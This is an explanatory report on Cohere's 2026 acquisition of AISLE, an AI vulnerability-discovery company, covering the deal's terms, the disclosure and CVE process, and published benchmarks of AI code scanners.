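# Cohere's acquisition of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities

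## Who are Cohere and AISLE, and what is a software vulnerability?

On 15 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that it had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE, a startup whose AI system finds security flaws in software and helps to fix them. A letter of intent records that two parties mean to make a deal. The purchase closed in November. AISLE announced it in its *Newsroom* on the 10th, under the headline "Goodbye AISLE, Hello Cohere Cyber", and Cohere confirmed it on the 13th.

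### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The company is headquartered in Toronto. Gomez, the chief executive, came from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. He co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need" while there, according to his speaker's biography in Webex's *AI & Enterprise Models*. The paper introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models.

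Cohere sells mainly to companies and governments. It makes foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that other products are built on, and some narrower models. Its models include Command, which generates text, Embed, which turns documents into numbers so that a computer can compare their meaning, and Rerank, which sorts search results by relevance. Its main product, North, combines these in a platform where a customer's staff can run AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. When Cohere raised $500 million in 2025, at a valuation of $6.8 billion, it listed the bank RBC, the telecoms company Bell, Oracle, Dell, Fujitsu and SAP among its partners.

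SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026) reported that Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion by April 2026 and planned to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. In May, Cohere bought Reliant AI, which makes AI tools for drug research and has offices in Montréal and Berlin. By the time the AISLE deal closed, Cohere had more than 800 staff and had secured most of a C$7 billion funding round, according to Scott's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

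Cohere uses the terms "sovereign AI" and "air-gapped" in nearly everything it publishes about itself. Sovereign AI is AI that a government or company can run under its own control, on infrastructure and under laws it chooses. An air-gapped system runs on computers with no connection to outside networks, and is the strictest setting for sovereign AI. For example, a defence ministry that keeps its files on an air-gapped network cannot send them to a model in somebody else's data centre, so the model has to run on the ministry's network. Cohere offers to install its products on air-gapped systems, as well as in a customer's private cloud or server rooms.

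### AISLE

AISLE is much younger and smaller than Cohere. Ondrej Vlcek, Jaya Baloo and Stanislav Fort started it in 2024 and kept it out of public view until 16 October 2025, almost exactly a year before Cohere announced the letter of intent.

Vlcek, the chief executive, had spent more than two decades in the security industry. He ran Avast, the Czech antivirus company, and was then president of its parent, Gen Digital. Baloo, the chief operating officer, had been chief information security officer (the executive responsible for an organisation's own defences) at the Dutch telecoms operator KPN, at Avast and at the security firm Rapid7. Fort, the chief scientist, came from AI research and had worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Stability AI. These details come from the company's launch release (AISLE, 2025). AISLE had an incentive to present its founders well, but the posts are easy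 to check, and trade reporters repeated them without dispute.

The same release is the best published source on who funded the company's early work. It lists four angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies): Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google; Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models; Olivier Pomel, chief executive of the monitoring company Datadog; and Aparna Chennapragada, a chief product officer at Microsoft. It does not include how much they invested.

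AISLE described its product at launch as a "cyber reasoning system". SecurityWeek's *AISLE Emerges From Stealth With AI-Based Reasoning System to Remediate Vulnerabilities* traces the phrase to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2016 for machines that could find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. AISLE's system looks for flaws in a customer's software and drafts repairs, which people then review.

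The company spent much of its first public year looking for flaws in widely used free software and publishing what it found. Its releases included reports of 12 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL in January 2026 and 38 in the medical records system OpenEMR in April, and a review of the file-transfer tool curl in October. By then, it said it had found more than 500 flaws in total. In June it added Snapshot, a version of its scanner that runs inside a customer's own network, including air-gapped networks. The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* (2026) described the intended buyers as banks and defence contractors whose data rules keep them from using cloud security tools. AISLE was therefore already selling to the kind of customer Cohere was trying to win, four months before the two companies announced anything.

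About 50 people worked full time at AISLE in October 2026, according to a company spokesperson cited in *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (McLauchlan, 2026).

Sources differ on where AISLE is based. McLauchlan calls it Czech and Prague-based, and refers to a Prague headquarters with an engineering hub that would become Cohere's Prague office. Evertiq's *Cohere to acquire AISLE to advance cyber-resilient sovereign AI* (2026) also calls it "Prague-based" and "a Czech company". The article otherwise follows Cohere's announcement closely, but the announcement does not call AISLE Czech and refers to expanding the company's "existing presence" in Prague. AISLE's profile on the jobs site Built In lists its headquarters in San Francisco and gives it 37 employees, a count evidently from an earlier date. AISLE's press releases carry both cities in the dateline, and Deschamps's *AI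 firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026), written for The Canadian Press, describes the company as "split between San Francisco and Prague".

That last description fits the evidence best, though it leaves some people out, since an AISLE job advertisement mentioned a team spread across the United States, Europe and Israel. All of these labels are based on offices, staff and the company's description of itself, not on where AISLE was legally registered, which can be a different place. The choice of label matters a little more than usual because Cohere presented the purchase as an investment in Europe.

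### From flaw to fix

AISLE's business, and most of the claims about it, depend on a process that few people outside the security industry see. The hypothetical example below shows how that process works.

Suppose a gardening club keeps its recipes in a program called Potluck. Potluck is open source, so anyone can read its code, and a few volunteers maintain it in their spare time. Members can mark a recipe as private, which prevents anyone else from opening it, but the search page still lists its title. Any member who searches for "soup" can learn that the treasurer has a private soup recipe.

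This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should not allow. A misspelt button would be an ordinary bug, but the search page gets around a limit that Potluck is supposed to enforce, even if an attacker gains little by doing so. The volunteers don't know the flaw exists, so it is also a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers did not know about when somebody found it.

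Many people use "zero-day" only for flaws that attackers are already using, which is why the word sounds alarming. AISLE's launch release uses it in one place for flaws "known and used by malicious actors" and in another for any flaw not yet known. The broader sense applies to AISLE's counts, so a zero-day counted there may be trivial and may never have harmed anyone.

**Discovery.** A researcher or an AI system reads Potluck's code and flags two suspicious places: the search page and the page that prints a recipe list. The second report is a false positive, a reported flaw that turns out not to be one, because an earlier step in the program has already removed the private recipes from the list. Ruling out a false positive takes more work than producing one, since someone has to trace the code by hand or build a test, and the volunteers must do this if the finder doesn't.

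**Rating.** The finder then estimates how much harm the flaw could do, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS turns answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether they need an account, into a score from 0 to 10. The severity rating is this score or the label that goes with it. A leak of recipe titles to people who already have accounts might score 4.3, near the bottom of the medium band. The bands below are the standard ones listed by NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The waiting times are specific to AISLE and come from its *CNA Disclosure Policy* (2026).

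| Severity rating | Score | How long AISLE waits before publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | 60 days, or less if attackers are already using the flaw |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | 90 days, or up to 120 if the fix is making progress |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | 90 days, with extensions for complex fixes |
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | Up to 120 days |

The finder of a flaw customarily tells the maintainers privately, so that a fix is ready before the public learns of it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. If the finder posted the Potluck flaw on a public forum instead, every club using the software would be exposed, with no fix to install. Under AISLE's policy, the company spends up to a week checking and rating a flaw, then writes to the project's security contact on day 7 and expects an acknowledgement by day 14.

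A deadline stands behind the courtesy. If the maintainers stay silent, AISLE tries other routes, such as a national computer emergency team, and keeps a record of its attempts. It then publishes anyway when the period runs out, on the view that a vendor should not be able to bury a flaw by ignoring it. It may also publish early if attacks have begun or a patch is already out. (The policy is slightly loose about the arithmetic. It counts the 90 days from the first notice to the maintainers, but its timetable puts publication on day 90 after discovery, a week sooner.)

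**The maintainer's judgement.** A maintainer looks after an open-source project, judges reports of flaws and releases fixes. Potluck's maintainer reproduces the search for "soup", sees the treasurer's title and agrees that something is wrong. She might instead have answered that titles were always meant to be visible, in which case the help page would be wrong and there would be no vulnerability. Or she might have accepted the bug but thought it too slight to treat as a security matter. This step matters in judging a security company's record because the maintainer knows what the program is supposed to do and has no stake in how many flaws the company finds. Cohere relied on this point in its October announcement, writing that the relevant maintainers had independently reviewed AISLE's finds.

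To fix the flaw, somebody changes the search page so that it checks permission before it lists a title. The finder may send a proposed patch with the report, as AISLE's system is designed to do, but the maintainer decides whether to accept it. She may well rewrite it, since the patch has to close the leak without breaking the search box.

Before publication, the flaw gets an entry, called a CVE, in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. The entry's identifier lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Without it, the club's IT helper might read two differently worded warnings about Potluck and take them for two problems. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* define a CNA as an organisation with authority to assign identifiers and publish the accompanying records within its own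 scope. Many large software vendors are CNAs for their own products.

AISLE became a CNA in July 2026 under ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which oversees a group of 20 such authorities. At first its scope covered only flaws in its own products. On 26 August, AISLE (2026) announced that it had widened this scope to include flaws its researchers find in other people's software, where no other CNA has a closer claim. AISLE could now number the recipe leak itself, unless Potluck had its own CNA, in which case AISLE would have to leave the numbering to that CNA. Any CVE issued before late August 2026 for a flaw AISLE found in outside software therefore came from another authority.

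A CVE means that a CNA accepted the flaw as real and distinct from others on the list. It doesn't measure the flaw's importance. The secret soup and a flaw that let a stranger take over a hospital's servers would each get one CVE.

**Publication and updates.** On the agreed day, the maintainer releases a new version of Potluck, the CVE record becomes public, and the finder publishes an advisory with the affected versions, the score and a link to the fix. The flaw remains on every computer that runs the old version. The club has good reason to install the update soon, because people can now use the published details to exploit the flaw.

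Organisations with thousands of programs to look after are often slow to fix vulnerabilities in them. When AISLE launched, Vlcek said that even a critical vulnerability took 45 days to fix on average, while SecurityWeek reported that attackers took five days to exploit one. Vlcek was selling a remedy for that delay, and such averages depend heavily on which organisations and flaws are counted. But the gap explains why AISLE has always advertised fixing flaws as much as finding them, since only finding more would add to the backlog of customers who already can't keep up.

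## What was agreed in October 2026, and how did the deal close?

Cohere announced on 15 October that it intended to buy AISLE. At that stage, either company could probably still have withdrawn. The purchase became final less than four weeks later, and the two companies published little about what happened in between.

### What a letter of intent does

Companies usually sign a letter of intent early in an acquisition, when they have agreed on the deal's broad terms but their lawyers have not yet written the contract. Its commercial terms, including any price, are normally non-binding, so both sides can still renegotiate them.

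Some practical promises are normally binding. A confidentiality clause bars each company from passing on what it learns about the other. An exclusivity clause, or "no-shop", bars the seller from negotiating with other buyers for a fixed period, often one to three months. Many letters also specify who pays the lawyers and which country's law applies.

Buyers want exclusivity because they are about to spend money on due diligence, the inspection of a company's accounts, contracts and technology before a purchase. If, to take a made-up example, Cohere's lawyers had discovered that a former contractor still owned part of the code in AISLE's scanner, Cohere could have asked for a lower price, told AISLE to buy out the contractor first, or dropped the deal. If a rival had offered AISLE twice as much in the same weeks, an exclusivity clause would have kept AISLE from pursuing the offer until the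 clause expired.

At this stage, the parties still have to agree on the final contract, which sets the price, how and when the buyer pays, and the seller's warranties. These are promises about the state of the company that the buyer can sue over if they prove false. The deal must also still get any consent it needs from shareholders or regulators. The line between binding and non-binding terms isn't always clear, so the exact wording of a letter matters. Courts have sometimes awarded damages against a company that signed a supposedly non-binding document and then negotiated in bad faith.

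Neither Cohere nor AISLE published their letter, so it is unknown whether it included exclusivity, a deadline or an agreed price. The clauses described above are only what such letters usually contain.

Cohere's announcement was slightly inconsistent about how firm the deal was. It called the deal a "proposed agreement" and said AISLE "would deepen" Cohere's presence in Europe, but it also said "AISLE's team is joining Cohere". The phrase "letter of intent" appears in the page's web address but not in the announcement itself. The reporters Deschamps and McLauchlan both wrote that Cohere had signed a letter of intent, and Hospodářské noviny's *Nové angažmá Ondřeje Vlčka* (2026), a story by the Czech news agency ČTK, described a preliminary agreement on the intention to buy.

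### From announcement to closing

The companies have given only a brief account of how the talks started. *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize*, Brejlová's report for the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, summarises a LinkedIn post in which Vlcek wrote that he first dealt with Cohere while working with a customer, and that the two teams gradually found that their technologies complemented each other. He did not name the customer or say when this happened.

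Vlcek said in an interview after the closing that they hadn't wanted to sell right away, but the chance would not come again (Mareš, 2026, *Nechtěli jsme to hned prodat, ale tahle šance se neopakuje*). He added that he didn't quite regard the sale as an exit, the industry's word for founders cashing out, because he was staying on.

Deschamps noted that Cohere gave no expected closing date on 15 October. On 10 November, AISLE announced that the purchase had closed and that it was now Cohere Cyber. Vlcek also posted the news on LinkedIn. Brejlová, in *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle*, quoted him as saying that the company was closing one chapter and opening another "with even greater ambitions".

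The companies must have signed a binding purchase agreement during those 26 days, but neither announced it. Buyers of small private companies often sign and close on the same day, which would explain the lack of an announcement. The exact closing date isn't public either, but AISLE's notice shows that the deal had closed by 10 November.

On Friday 13 November, Cohere announced "the completion of our acquisition of AISLE". The same post said, more loosely, that Cohere was "welcoming the team behind cubic", a London-based company that makes AI tools for reviewing code. Scott reported both as acquisitions and wrote that this appeared to be the first sign that Cohere was buying cubic. Cohere had announced the AISLE deal a month before it closed, but announced the cubic deal only once it was done.

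In the same post, Cohere wrote that with AISLE and cubic it had "completed four strategic M&A transactions this year" (M&A stands for mergers and acquisitions). It counted the merger with Aleph Alpha among the four, but on the same day Scott described that merger as still in the final stages of completion. Cohere's wording on Aleph Alpha had also varied in October. The AISLE announcement on Cohere's site refers to a "partnership" with the German company, while the version distributed by the press release service WebWire a day later lists Aleph Alpha among Cohere's "acquisitions". Cohere's use of "completed" is therefore weak evidence on its own that a deal had closed, but the seller had announced the AISLE closing three days earlier.

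### Did any regulator have to approve the purchase?

There is no known report of a regulatory approval for the AISLE deal. In October, McLauchlan wrote that the Aleph Alpha deal was subject to regulatory approvals, but he did not say this about AISLE. Cohere's announcement listed no approvals or other conditions. When the deal closed, neither Scott nor Brejlová mentioned a review.

That is fairly weak evidence that no review took place. Both the United States and the Czech Republic can review foreign takeovers on security grounds, and the US review committee keeps its filings confidential. ČTK's story in Hospodářské noviny called AISLE an American start-up. If AISLE was legally an American company, the committee could plausibly have taken an interest, because a Canadian buyer was taking control of a company that finds flaws in critical software.

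The speed of the deal suggests that regulators did not formally review it, since such reviews often take more than a month. But the companies could have approached regulators before announcing the deal, so the timing doesn't rule out a review.

### New roles for the founders

Cohere was most specific about the three founders. The table combines the titles in Cohere's October announcement with their previous jobs.

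| Founder | Role at AISLE | Role at Cohere | What the new job covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ondrej Vlcek | Chief executive | Senior vice president, Cohere Cyber | Running the new cybersecurity business worldwide |
| Jaya Baloo | Chief operating officer | Chief information security officer | Security across the whole of Cohere |
| Stanislav Fort | Chief scientist and chief technology officer | Vice president, AI security | AI security research, and work on Cohere's own models |

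The job descriptions in the announcement divide Vlcek, Baloo and Fort among three parts of Cohere, although the heading above them placed all three "within newly-formed Cohere Cyber". Only Vlcek's job fits that heading. Baloo's job is to protect Cohere itself, including its offices, systems and data, rather than to sell security to customers. Fort joins the group that researches and trains Cohere's models. According to an AISLE statement that Brejlová quoted, he will work with Ivan Zhang, Cohere's chief technology officer, to connect security research with the training of foundation models.

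Baloo may have a second title. In November, Brejlová wrote that Baloo would also become "CIO", which normally stands for chief information officer, the executive who runs a company's internal computer systems, but the Czech words beside the abbreviation translate more literally as "technology director". Brejlová's October article gave only the security title, and so did Cohere on 13 November, three days after AISLE announced the closing. Some companies combine the two jobs, but Cohere had not confirmed the extra role in either announcement.

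Cohere's November post, published after it owned AISLE, repeated the October job descriptions almost word for word. In both, Vlcek "will become" senior vice president, and Cohere gave no start dates in either.

### Staff and the Prague office

All of AISLE's roughly 50 full-time employees were to move to Cohere. An AISLE spokesperson told McLauchlan this in October, and Cohere told Reuters the same, according to ČTK's story in Hospodářské noviny. Brejlová wrote that "most" of the team would move, but "all" is more likely to be an accurate description of the plan because both the buyer and the seller said it. Nobody has published a count since the closing, so it is not known whether every employee accepted.

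The newcomers add about 6% to Cohere's workforce. Brejlová noted that Vlcek did not say how many people the Cohere Cyber division would employ.

The employees may also have made money from the sale. A caption to the interview by Mareš says they will also get their share. This could mean money for shares or options they already held, or bonuses for staying on.

Besides taking over AISLE's Prague office, Cohere said it would make the city its "global center for AI cybersecurity and autonomous security systems" and promised "a substantial long-term investment" there. It gave no amount, number of jobs or timetable. In its November post, Cohere repeated the sentence unchanged, still saying it "plans" to do this. Outsiders will find it hard to judge later whether Cohere kept its promise, because a larger office with a few dozen new engineers might qualify, as might a much bigger research centre.

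### How much did Cohere pay?

Neither company disclosed the price. Deschamps reported on the day of the announcement that Cohere had not revealed the deal's value or structure, and Scott reported in November that the financial terms were still undisclosed. Both companies were privately held, so they didn't have to publish these figures.

The closest thing to a price estimate comes from Mareš in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, who called the sale a "miliardová" transaction, meaning one worth a billion or billions. His introduction gives no currency, exact figure or source for the word, so it is best treated as a journalist's loose estimate.

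In a Czech newspaper, the adjective most naturally refers to crowns. ČTK's October story in Hospodářské noviny converted $20 billion into 434.3 billion crowns, or about 21.7 crowns to the dollar. At that rate, one billion crowns is about $46 million. The adjective could equally describe several billion crowns, so $46 million is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

Mareš may also have hinted at an upper limit on the price. He recalled that Vlcek had once said he had no doubt AISLE would become a unicorn, a start-up worth at least $1 billion, and then wrote that things had turned out differently. If Mareš was referring to AISLE's value, the price was below $1 billion. But he may have meant only that AISLE gave up its independence before reaching that value.

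A range from $46 million to $1 billion is too wide to show whether Cohere got a bargain or overpaid. The size of its commitment depends on where in that range the price fell. The same ČTK story put the value of Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha at an estimated $20 billion, of which the low end would be about 0.2% and the high end 5%.

The form of payment is also undisclosed. If Cohere paid in cash, AISLE's founders and investors received a fixed sum and have no stake in how Cohere performs, unless they negotiated one separately. If it paid in shares, the value they received depends on Cohere's future, and a headline price would depend on how the two sides valued those shares. Many start-up acquisitions combine cash and shares, and hold back part of the payment until the founders have stayed for a few years. Vlcek's remark that he isn't leaving would fit either that arrangement or a plain cash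 sale.

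## How does AISLE say its system finds and helps fix vulnerabilities?

AISLE has described its commercial system only in outline, mostly in product pages and blog posts that also advertise it. In AISLE's fairly consistent account, AI agents read a customer's code, identify possible flaws, challenge one another's findings, rank those that remain, write a fix and test it. A person then decides what to do with the result. AISLE has published far more detail about two simple scanners it built for research. Most of its specific figures come from those scanners, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the paid product works.

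### How older scanners work

For about two decades, companies have checked source code with static application security testing (SAST), which examines a program without running it. Traditional SAST tools apply rules that people have written, such as one that flags any place where text typed by a user goes straight into a database command. These tools are fast and give repeatable results, but they miss flaws that nobody wrote a rule for, and broad rules flag a lot of harmless code.

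The recipe leak in the imaginary program Potluck is hard to spot because no single line of the search page looks dangerous. To notice the missing permission check, a reader has to understand that private recipes should stay private. AISLE's *SAST, rebuilt from scratch with AI*, an undated product page, claims that language models can understand this kind of intent and so find logic and access-control errors that pattern matching misses.

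The size of that advantage depends on who measures it. In August 2026, Vlcek wrote in *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code* that a small AI model found 68% of a set of 95 real flaws, while the best traditional scanner, Snyk Code, found 12.1%. The set came from *HoF-Bench* (2026), by Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, who all worked for or with AISLE. AISLE's system had originally found all 95 flaws, some of them in projects such as curl that already ran static scanners continuously. Developers of those projects had probably fixed the flaws their scanners could detect before AISLE looked.

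Snyk's own researchers got nearly the opposite result when they tested scanners on 108 flaws in 20 web applications (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*). Snyk Code found 89 flaws, and the best AI configuration, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 5, found 85. The two tools combined found 101. The researchers did not test AISLE, and they had planted many of the flaws with an AI coding assistant.

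Artificial flaws may explain much of the gap. Vlcek cited a 2022 study in which commercial scanners caught about 95% of artificial flaws but missed 47% to 80% of real ones. Still, Snyk's result is some evidence against Vlcek's view that keeping an older scanner alongside an AI one mostly adds noise.

### Finding candidates

A customer starts by connecting its code repositories and can also explain in plain language what matters in its software. AISLE's *The Sovereign AI Vulnerability Management Platform* describes "thousands of agents" that reason in parallel about the code, the outside components it depends on and how the parts fit together. According to AISLE's *Why AI-Native Cybersecurity Is the Best Approach to Vulnerability Management*, some agents choose which functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) are worth examining.

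AISLE combines this reading with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see if it crashes. Its AI picks the targets and prepares the tests and starting inputs, and standard fuzzing tools run the tests. A crash is stronger evidence of a flaw than a model's analysis, but many flaws never cause one. Potluck, for example, would leak recipe titles without any sign of trouble.

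The main risk at this stage is missing a flaw. If the agents choosing functions skip the search page, no later step can find the leak. Tal and colleagues measured this problem in another scanner, DeepSec, which selects files before any AI model reads them. For 52 of the 108 flaws, DeepSec selected none of the relevant files.

Chance also affects which flaws a model finds. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), the model GLM-5.3 found 127 confirmed flaws in one run and 115 in another on the same benchmark, but only 82 appeared in both.

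AISLE has not published a miss rate for its product. It would struggle to calculate one, since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. Vlcek did concede that AI tools still rarely report some classes of flaw, such as absolute path traversal, where a program can be made to open files outside the folder it should keep to. (AISLE uses exactly that flaw as the demonstration on its product page.)

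### Checking and ranking

Other agents then check whether the flaw is real, a step AISLE calls a "sieve". They examine the same code independently, trace where data goes and "argue" about the finding. AISLE ranks the flaws that pass this check by their likely effect on the customer's business, rather than by severity score alone. A bad ranking could leave a serious flaw at the bottom of a long queue, and AISLE hasn't published its ranking method or any measure of how often the order is right.

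It has been much more willing to publish figures on false positives, but they don't quite agree.

| AISLE's claim | Source | False findings implied per 100 reported |
|---|---|---|
| 91% "true positive rate" on real-world code | AISLE, product page, November 2026 | About 9 |
| "Effective" false positive rate below 5% | Vlcek, August 2026 | Fewer than 5 |
| False positive rate below 10% | AISLE, scanner page, undated | Fewer than 10 |
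| Removes 95% of false positives | AISLE, online guide, undated | Impossible to tell |

The last claim sounds like the second but refers to a different measure. If the first agents reported 100 real flaws and 1,000 false ones, removing 95% of the false ones would leave 50, so a third of the 150 remaining findings would still be wrong.

The 91% figure is also ambiguous. In statistics, "true positive rate" normally means the share of real flaws that a tool finds. AISLE more likely means the share of its findings that are real, because the first meaning would require a complete list of the real flaws. But the second meaning implies that 9% of findings are false, which is hard to reconcile with "below 5%" unless AISLE measured different customers or counted differently. AISLE has not said which codebases any of these figures come from or who judged the findings.

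AISLE says curl's maintainers rejected only one of 29 AISLE reports in August 2026 as a false positive, or about 3%. This is the closest thing to an outside check, but it covers a single project. The rate may also understate how often the software itself produces false positives, because AISLE has time to check each flaw before reporting it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, described the findings as "backed up by a team of skilled humans" in a testimonial that AISLE published.

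### Writing and testing the fix

For each confirmed flaw, AISLE's agents write a patch meant to match the customer's existing style. AISLE says this may be the hardest part of the process, since even a company's own engineers disagree about the best way to fix things. The agents then test the patch in an isolated environment, using the customer's automated tests and new ones they write. At its launch in 2025, AISLE described this step as checking fixes against an "AI twin" of the customer's software, a continuously updated copy that could simulate the effects of a change.

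AISLE acknowledges that a fix may not fully close a vulnerability, or may break something else. For example, a patch for Potluck might hide private titles on the search page but leave them visible on a page of recent recipes. It might also stop the treasurer from seeing their own recipes. Tests catch these mistakes only if a person or an agent thought to check for them.

AISLE says developers accept 85% of its proposed fixes. This rate is a useful measure of whether developers like the fixes but a weak measure of whether the fixes work, since a developer might reject a sound fix for its style or accept one that leaves part of the vulnerability in place. AISLE hasn't published how many accepted fixes later proved incomplete.

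AISLE also says fixing a flaw takes an average of four days "in collaborative mode", a term it does not define, against an industry standard of 135 days. This comparison favors AISLE more than the one Vlcek made at launch, which used a benchmark of 45 days for critical flaws only.

A customer's developers review each patch and decide whether to merge it, and AISLE feeds their responses back into the system to improve later findings. For open-source software, AISLE reports the flaw to the maintainers, who decide whether to merge a patch.

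### What AISLE has not disclosed

AISLE does not name the foundation models behind its commercial product. It calls the system "model-agnostic", meaning customers can choose the models. In a customer's cloud account, the system can use leading commercial models and custom ones. On disconnected networks, it uses open models that AISLE has fine-tuned, or trained further, for security work. AISLE's *Sovereign AI Cybersecurity Systems Are More Cost-Efficient Than Frontier Models* says that small specialist models handle many of the tasks and that AISLE reserves larger models for work they do better.

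Fort, the chief scientist, has written that AISLE used Anthropic's models among others in its first year but got its best results with models from elsewhere. He did not say which. AISLE has also kept private the product's instructions to its agents, the data it used for fine-tuning and the number of candidates the sieve rejects. Companies with competitors normally keep such details secret, but doing so makes AISLE's central technical argument harder to test.

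### "System over Model"

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The finds Anthropic publicised included a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a flaw in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, another operating system.

Fort replied the same day in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, arguing that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". The system is everything around the model: the steps that choose what it reads, give it background, check its answers and filter out mistakes. AISLE later named this thesis "System over Model". Its modest form is that the system matters as much as the model.

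Fort's reasoning is that finding flaws is more like a search than an IQ test. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he compared it to looking for keys lost in an enormous building, where you could hire a genius to guess their location or send a hundred competent people to check every room. A cheap model can read all the code, while the cost of an expensive one may force its user to choose where to look. AISLE had an obvious interest in this conclusion because it sells a system rather than models, which are what Anthropic sells.

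In his first test, Fort gave the code containing the two publicised flaws to eight small or cheap models, most of them with weights anyone can download. Each model got the relevant function and some background in a single request, with no tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, a missing length check. The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how very large numbers wrap round to small ones, was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave the whole explanation. Kimi K2 gave part of it, and Qwen3 32B's answer described the code as robust.

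Fort called this unevenness a "jagged frontier". GPT-OSS-120b, the best performer on OpenBSD, failed a much simpler test in which a short program looked unsafe but wasn't. The smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed the same test.

A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the fixed code. On 9 April, Fort reran the test on both versions of the function, using six models with three runs each, and published the results. The models found the flaw every time, but in 12 of 18 runs they also reported a flaw in the repaired code. A tool that raised this many false alarms would be useless on its own, and Fort took the result as more evidence that the surrounding system was essential.

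A week after the first post, Fort, in *System Over Model*, described a small system built to test the idea. The program, nano-analyzer, is a single file of about 1,700 lines that AISLE released for anyone to use. It works on one source file at a time, in three stages:

- A cheap model writes a short security briefing on the file, noting for example where outside data enters.
- A model uses the briefing to look for flaws.
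- Models review each finding over several rounds, searching the rest of the project for evidence, and a final model rules on whether it is valid.

Fort ran six models through it, this time on the entire 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw.

| Test | Code supplied | Runs that found the flaw | Runs that correctly cleared the fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request, 9 April | One function | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
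| nano-analyzer, 14 April | One whole file | 13 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The two tests used different sets of models, so their totals aren't directly comparable, but both included GPT-OSS-20b. Alone, it wrongly flagged the fixed code as vulnerable in all three runs. Inside nano-analyzer, it correctly judged the fixed code safe in all three, but missed the real flaw once. Three runs are very few, but this is probably the clearest evidence in either post that a system can correct a model's weakness.

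### Does it work on a whole project?

The main objection to these tests is that Fort had already done the hard part by narrowing down the code the models had to examine. Checking Potluck's search page for a flaw is much easier than searching the whole program for one. Fort had conceded much of this in the first post, where he called the results an upper bound on what the models would manage in a fully autonomous scan. His OpenBSD prompt also told the models to consider number wraparound, which is central to the OpenBSD flaw.

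Semgrep, which sells code scanners, tested this objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It asked five models, including the leading ones then on sale to the public, to find the same two flaws, using a plain prompt and giving each model eight attempts per flaw. Given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in only one of 40 attempts for OpenBSD and two of 40 for FreeBSD. Given just the function, the three commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts. The OpenBSD results also improved, though Google's Gemini still missed the flaw every time.

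Semgrep's experiment shows how much the choice of code matters, but it also gives Fort some support. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in two of eight attempts on the whole FreeBSD file with Semgrep's plain request, and in all three attempts inside nano-analyzer. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the two tests were scored differently and AISLE had tuned its prompts for this broad type of flaw.

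Fort replied that a good system does the narrowing itself. Since nano-analyzer reads every file separately, he argued, its chance of catching a flaw in one file should be the same whether it scans only that file or an entire project. He then ran it on the whole kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, and the scan took ten hours. The weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in total.

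Hundreds of findings passed the program's own checks. Fort's team reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of AI coding assistants and reported several bugs. By the time of the post, a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. So a cheap model found real, unknown bugs without anyone pointing it to the code. Most of the findings went unreviewed, and Fort did not publish how many of the reviewed ones were false. He also expected nano-analyzer to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found.

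False positives complicate the argument about whole projects, because every extra file adds more false alarms even if a scanner's chance of spotting a flaw stays constant from file to file. In the blog post *System Over Model, Tested*, security researcher clearbluejar reports a rerun of nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models, Google's Gemma and GPT-OSS-20b. Both runs seemed to miss the known flaw. On repeat runs, Gemma found it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it through the final checks in 11 of 14.

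False positives were a bigger problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 supposedly valid findings, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the one the researcher was looking for. An extra step that checked whether an outsider could reach the code cut the 30 findings to five, and it kept the known flaw when the researcher fed that in separately. This supports Fort's claim that a better system can make up for a small model's weaknesses, but it also shows that AISLE's published scanner wasn't yet good enough to do so.

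HoF-Bench, AISLE's larger test from July, supplies the files that contain each flaw, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Ten small or inexpensive models made four passes over the 95 known flaws, and the best found 65. On flaws in C, a programming language used in much critical infrastructure, the median model found 31%. Simecek and colleagues state that the test does not measure searching a whole project or the rate of false positives. Vlcek nevertheless cited its figure of three to four findings per rediscovered flaw as evidence of few false alarms. Most files in a real project would contain no known flaw, so any false alarms in them would raise that figure.

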